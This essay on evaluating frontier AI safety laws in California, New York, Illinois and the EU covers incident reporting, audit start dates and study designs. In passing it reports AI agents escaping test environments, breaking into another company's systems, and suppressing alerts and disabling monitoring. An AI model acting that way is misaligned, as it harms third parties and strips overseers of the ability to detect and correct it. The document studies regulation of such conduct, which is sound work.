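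Senator Wiener blames the compromise that produced SB 53. He told Mission Local that his stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident if Newsom hadn't vetoed it. In July he had told KQED that he still considered SB 53 a strong law but didn't think the work was finished. His claim about SB 1047 is mainly about legal coverage. Nobody can observe whether that bill's audits and shutdown requirements would have prevented the intrusion.

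In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models that circumvent a developer's internal security. The monitoring requirement would probably help developers detect more incidents, so the number of known incidents could rise at first even if the amendment made testing safer.

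### More than 80 incidents

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both rest on laws that aren't specific to AI, so the case doesn't seem to test SB 53's own penalties. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

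The most useful part of the complaint for counting incidents is OpenAI's statement to Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that this is the company's own count and doesn't mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

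If OpenAI had exactly 80 such incidents in one year, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would be about 63 to 100, so a law that halved the rate would stand out clearly from random variation. The bigger problem is that a researcher would need the date of each incident to compare the periods before and after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI also presumably searched its records much harder after July than before.

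The disclosure of these incidents shows how much reporting can change without a new law. KQED's July article describes two escapes at OpenAI. By November the known total was above 80, after a company review, a state investigation and more journalism. Some incidents became public long after they happened. Mission Local mentions one from May, involving a German website, that Reuters linked to OpenAI only in September. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge in the second half of 2026 made up partly of older incidents.

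One company's disclosure can also prompt others to disclose. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they'd had no such incidents. A company with few public incidents may have safer models, monitor them less well or be less willing to disclose what it finds.

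Better models may also make detection harder. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says the complaint cites a discovery, which OpenAI reported in early October, that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents got better at this, reports could fall while incidents rose, and a law that had no effect would seem to be working.

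### What the case says about SB 53

The intrusion shows that, as the state interprets SB 53, a developer may not have to report a serious loss of control. If an attack on another company did not meet the reporting threshold, few of the other 80 or so incidents can have met it. The official count could therefore be zero or close to it, even though one developer admits to losing control of its agents dozens of times.

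Other parts of SB 53 do apply to this kind of risk, because the frameworks that large developers must follow have to cover models that get around oversight during internal use. However, at the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

The case is weak evidence about SB 53's average effect on incidents. Suppose developers would average 10 intrusions like this a year without the law and 5 with it. The chance of at least one in a year is 99.995% without the law and 99.3% with it, so seeing one hardly helps to tell an effective law from a useless one. Incidents that a law prevents don't make the news, so the famous cases will always be ones it didn't prevent.

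SB 53 and the EU duties both applied by July 2026, so the date of the intrusion doesn't help to separate the rules either. If the intrusion counts against one rule, it also counts against the other.

### What official figures will show

Official data on incidents exist, but the public can't see them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes a confidential portal where developers and members of the public file reports, but the page contained no figures in August 2026. SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports from California's public records law. In his announcement of 18 November, reproduced in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Newsom mentioned "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments, but didn't say how many reports the state has received under SB 53.

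From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public won't learn which models were involved, as Johnson (2025) noted for CalMatters shortly before the law took effect.

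These reports will be of limited use for measuring SB 53's effect. The reporting duty began with the law's other duties, so there is no comparable count from 2025. Without the developers' names, researchers also can't compare Meta with the Code's signatories, or adjust for how widely each company's agents are used. If the figures cover whole years, researchers can't compare the months before and after 2 August 2026, when enforcement of the EU duties began.

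The definition of a reportable incident may also change soon. In September Newsom asked for proposals to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the resulting recommendations, which would widen reporting and cut the deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the legislature agrees, the number of reports could jump from almost nothing to dozens in a year even if incidents did not increase. The state could keep the figures comparable by also publishing how many of the new reports would have met the old definition.

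State officials could estimate how many incidents nobody reports if they had two separate lists. Employees could provide the second list, since SB 53 also protects those who report catastrophic risks, and some of their reports may describe specific incidents. Suppose developers report 30 incidents and employees report 10, of which 6 are also on the developers' list. Developers would then have reported 60% of the incidents that employees reported. If they reported the same share of all incidents, the true total would be about 50 (30 / 0.6).

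This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Serious incidents probably appear on both more often, which would make the estimate too low. The method also misses incidents that nobody notices. Outsiders couldn't match the reports, because the attorney general's yearly report on employees' disclosures will be anonymised too. But state agencies can share both kinds of report, so California could match them internally.

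## Will the start dates from 2026 to 2028 separate the effects?

The later start dates could separate a few effects that the 2025 dates can't. The EU has two enforcement dates, 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 begin on 1 January 2027, and Illinois starts requiring outside audits a year later. The audit date is the most promising because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires outside audits.

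### The two EU enforcement dates

No other frontier AI rule took effect in August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU duties for new models. Comparing the periods before and after that date might therefore have shown what enforcement adds to duties that had already applied for a year. But the intrusion into Hugging Face had become public in July, and on 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training, as Axios reported.

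OpenAI could have paused because of the intrusion, the new risk of EU penalties, the Californian hearing on 10 August or the abilities of a model it was training. Anthropic described pauses of its own on 31 August, after disclosing similar breakouts. Both companies had just had incidents, so the incidents are the most likely main cause. Enforcement may still have contributed, since another breakout could now lead to a fine. More frequent data wouldn't separate the effects of the intrusion and enforcement, because the two were only weeks apart and companies often take longer than that to respond.

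The AI Office could better separate the effects of enforcement and the intrusion by looking at harmful manipulation, which the Code covers and which had little to do with the intrusion. Suppose signatories' reports contained 60% of the required detail on both cyber offence and manipulation before August 2026, then 85% on cyber offence and 70% on manipulation afterwards. If the intrusion affected only the cyber sections, enforcement and any general trend would explain the 10-point rise in manipulation. They would also explain 10 points of the 25-point rise in cyber offence, and the other 15 would reflect the intrusion or something else specific to that risk. The 10-point estimate would be too low if companies moved staff from manipulation to cyber work.

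The US government was also expanding its testing of new models in 2026. CSIS describes a June executive order that set up voluntary government access to models before release. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. All five have signed the Code's safety chapter, and Meta isn't among them. If the signatories now use more outside testing than Meta, these agreements could explain the gap as well as the Code could.

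In August 2027 the AI Office will also be able to enforce the duties for models that were on the market before August 2025. Until then, it can compare a company's newer models, for which it can impose penalties, with its older ones. The comparison probably won't show much, because developers will have replaced most of the older models by then and rarely write new safety reports for models they are about to retire.

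### New York and Illinois in January 2027

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law applies to the same companies and risks as SB 53. According to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. The RAISE Act sets the same limit, which takes effect on the same day as the Illinois one. If developers report faster in 2027, researchers won't be able to tell which law caused the change, because there will be no month when only one limit applies.

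The start dates let researchers estimate the joint effect of the New York and Illinois laws as long as California keeps its 15-day limit. The same incident will often be reportable in all three states, so researchers can compare when each state receives the report. If a developer reports to New York and Illinois on day 3 and to California on day 14, the gap shows the effect of the shorter limit. If it sends all three reports on day 3, California will receive reports faster than in 2026, even though its own law hasn't changed.

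This test needs few reports. If developers spread their 2026 reports evenly over the 15 days, each report would have a 20% chance of arriving within three days. Under that pattern, the chance that two reports in 2027 would both arrive within three days is only 4%. If half the 2026 reports already arrived that fast, it would take five reports in 2027, all arriving that fast, to get the chance below 5%. But California may receive almost no reports, because it interprets its definition of a critical safety incident so narrowly.

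Incidents that put people in imminent danger provide a check. California already requires developers to report these within 24 hours, and New York and Illinois set the same limit, so these reports shouldn't become faster in January 2027. If they do, something else has sped up reporting, perhaps better monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion. The Code is another possible cause, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

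METR notes that New York's RAISE Act requires more detailed safety frameworks than SB 53 does. Illinois's framework duty doesn't start until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If developers add the extra details to their frameworks around January 2027, New York's law is a better explanation than Illinois's. They could still be adding them early for Illinois, so researchers should leave out any detail that both New York and Illinois require.

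Illinois protects whistleblowers from January 2027, while CSIS found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act. METR notes that one of the Illinois provisions doesn't limit whom an employee may tell, so it may cover disclosures to journalists. Researchers could in principle compare disclosures by developers' staff in Chicago and New York, but Illinois probably has too few relevant employees.

Even with different start dates, most comparisons between states will fail because the same few companies have to follow all three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the laws amount to a national standard, since developers offer their models throughout the country. A company that writes one framework for all three states leaves no untreated state to compare with. The states, which CSIS calls test beds for AI policy, have shown which bills can pass, but they can't show as much about what the laws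 do.

### Illinois's audits in January 2028

From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the act's framework and transparency requirements. The state's framework duty starts on the same day, but large developers will already need a framework under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The audits are therefore the main new duty, and a change around that date in how reliably developers keep their promises would be evidence that the audits had an effect.

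According to METR, the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary, and the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own procedures but doesn't have to judge whether its models are safe, so a developer with weak thresholds could pass every year. The start date can therefore help identify an effect only on conduct that the developer has promised.

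An audit also gives developers a reason to promise less. Under SB 315, a developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A company that expects an auditor to examine 100 commitments may delete the 10 it has trouble keeping, which would raise its compliance from 90% to 100% without changing what its staff do. Researchers should track the same list of commitments from 2027 onward, including those that companies later delete.

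The biggest problem is that developers have almost 18 months between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its audit duty in January 2028, compared with 94 days for SB 53. Skadden advises them to use the time to build their compliance programmes. Some may hire auditors in 2027, and they have other reasons to do so. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. California's new laws on auditors could also lead companies to start early. If most developers already have an auditor when the Illinois duty begins, it will have little effect.

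A developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If auditors finish the first round near the end of 2028, some of these documents won't appear until January 2029.

### Could the dates still change?

Illinois itself seems unlikely to repeal SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists votes of 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. But states sometimes rewrite AI laws before they take effect, as New York did with the RAISE Act. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how Colorado replaced its broader AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits against it from xAI and the Justice Department. In California, the proposed 48-hour limit for reporting critical incidents would end the comparison with the 72-hour states.

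Congress is the larger threat to the 2028 date. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the ban covers laws that states have already passed, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) removes most of that doubt by naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets.

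Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she published an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January, which improves the prospects of her version.

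| What Congress does | 72-hour limits | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|
| Passes nothing | Start in January 2027 | Start in January 2028 |
| Passes the July version | States probably can't enforce them after it takes effect | A federal annual audit probably replaces them |
| Passes Trahan's November version | Survive if they are more protective than the federal rule | Survive if they are more protective, perhaps alongside federal audits |

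The January 2027 dates look fairly safe. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, in September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

A federal law could ruin the audit test even if Illinois kept its date. The bill's July version gives a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write the minimum requirements for frameworks and the licensing rules for outside verifiers. If Congress passed it on 1 July 2027 and the 180 days started then, the deadline would be 28 December, four days before Illinois's audits begin.

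It would also make any series of incident counts inconsistent over time, because the July version, unlike SB 53, treats loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt.

More state laws may follow. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a frontier AI bill that failed in 2026, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The failed version used SB 53's compute threshold and gave developers 15 days to report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Researchers could have distinguished little of its effect from that of SB 53.

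### What evaluators need to prepare

Researchers should write down their outcomes, time windows and predictions before each date. This stops them from choosing whichever result looks best afterwards, though it doesn't identify an effect by itself. If a researcher tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% level and no rule has any effect, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 64%. For January 2027, one prediction could be that most reports to California arrive within three days, with no change for the 24-hour reports. For 2028, another could be that, in the months before audits begin, companies delete the commitments that are easiest to check.

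Writing such a plan takes a few days and costs almost nothing. Medical researchers routinely register plans for their trials, but nobody seems to have published a similar plan for the frontier AI rules. A plan for January 2027 has to be ready within weeks.

Someone also has to archive every version of the developers' documents. Daily copies would show when a company added or removed a commitment, which would help distinguish early responses from late ones. Zhu has already built such a collection, but couldn't recover the compliance frameworks that Anthropic had withdrawn. An automated archive would be cheap, though someone would have to check it regularly. The law requires developers to keep the unredacted audit reports for as long as they deploy the model plus five years.

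Giving researchers access to confidential filings would take more work, because the states would have to vet them, secure the data and perhaps amend their confidentiality rules. Researchers need the dates of incident reports in California, New York and Illinois to estimate the joint effect of the 72-hour limits, and California's reports from 2026 are the only baseline. They could also use the confidential summaries of internal-use risks to see whether developers' assessments change when the other states start asking for them. The states could model access on SB 315's terms for auditors, who may have to work on the developer's premises, accept limits on copying and sign confidentiality agreements. METR's summary of the state laws mentions no similar access for researchers.

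Illinois's auditors could help fill in the missing baseline. No audits exist from before 2028, so a finding that a company followed 85% of its commitments wouldn't show whether audits had improved anything. But auditors will see dated records, such as test logs and minutes of safety reviews. If they noted when the company began each practice, researchers could reconstruct its compliance in 2027. This would add some hours to each audit, and Illinois could ask for it in guidance.

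### Drawing lots for audits

The most informative design would randomize the order of audits. Suppose three of seven developers had their first audit early in 2028 and the other four had theirs late in the year. By summer, researchers could compare the three audited companies with the other four. There are 35 ways to choose the three, so if audits did nothing, the chance that the early companies also showed the three largest improvements would be 1 in 35. Comparing Meta with the Code's signatories can't give evidence this strong, because the equivalent chance there can't fall below 1 in 7.

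This would measure the effect of completing an audit, which is smaller than the effect of the audit requirement if the other four companies are already preparing for theirs. The cost would be modest, since every company needs an audit that year anyway. But SB 315 lets developers hire their own auditors, so Illinois would probably need the developers' agreement or a change in the law. Researchers writing for Evidence for Action recommend random start dates for social policies in general, not for these audits specifically.

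Auditors could also choose at random which commitments to examine most closely. If seven developers had 80 commitments each, auditors could examine half of each company's commitments in depth in 2028 and all of them equally closely in 2029. If the 2029 audits found that companies followed 90% of the commitments examined in depth in 2028 and 80% of the others, the 10-point difference would be about three times its standard error of 3 points.

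The comparison is within each company, so it isn't affected by differences between companies or by rules that affect all commitments equally. It would measure what close checking adds to an ordinary audit, but would underestimate this if a company responded to a close check by improving everything. The main drawback is the extra work in the second year, and the results wouldn't arrive until late 2029 or 2030. Sampling is normal in auditing, so this may be easier to arrange than a random order, but nobody seems to have proposed it for SB 315.

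Congress could provide for something similar. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, outside verifiers would assess the largest developers at least every six months, and more often where they saw greater risk. Developers with more dangerous models would then be assessed more often, so a simple comparison could make assessments look harmful. The bill also lets the new federal official order extra assessments to check earlier findings. Choosing some of these at random would avoid the problem, if the official could justify them as necessary under the bill.

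### Waiting for evidence or acting without it

Legislators who wait until 2029 could learn whether audits make developers keep their promises before requiring audits elsewhere. The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, warns that acting too early risks entrenching ineffective policies, while delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. Waiting also protects the evidence, because if another state began requiring audits in mid-2027, researchers could no longer use the Illinois start date to see what happens when audits first become compulsory.

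But the evidence may be out of date by the time it is published. The first audits may not all be public until January 2029, about 25 months after December 2026. Even at the slowest rate considered earlier, a doubling every 196 days, the tasks that leading models can handle would by then be about 15 times as long as in December 2026. Fiefia similarly called three years "a lifetime in AI" when discussing a proposed three-year ban on state laws.

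To see where the two sides disagree, suppose a rule costs $100 million a year and, if it works, prevents an average of $1 billion in harm a year. Legislators will learn in two years whether it works, and can repeal it if it doesn't.

| Chance that the rule works | Expected net benefit per year | Result of waiting two years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $200 million | Loses $400 million |
| 10% | Zero | No difference |
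| 5% | −$50 million | Saves $100 million |

Weak evidence can justify a rule if the harm is large enough and the rule is easy to repeal. Waiting looks better if the rule would be hard to repeal or would destroy the only good test.

The costs are no better known than the benefits. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI, and it covers state AI laws in general rather than the few frontier laws.

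The case for acting is strongest for rules that also produce evidence. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Incident reports and published frameworks help researchers even if they don't make anyone safer. Stricter rules, such as a ban on releasing certain models, produce less information and do more harm if they are mistaken.

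Legislators can still choose start dates that make the effects easier to separate. A state that adopts a 72-hour reporting limit in 2027 could start it on 1 July 2027 rather than 1 January 2028, when Illinois's audits begin. It could also start reporting and audits at least a year apart. This would delay some duties but give researchers a better chance of finding out which ones worked.
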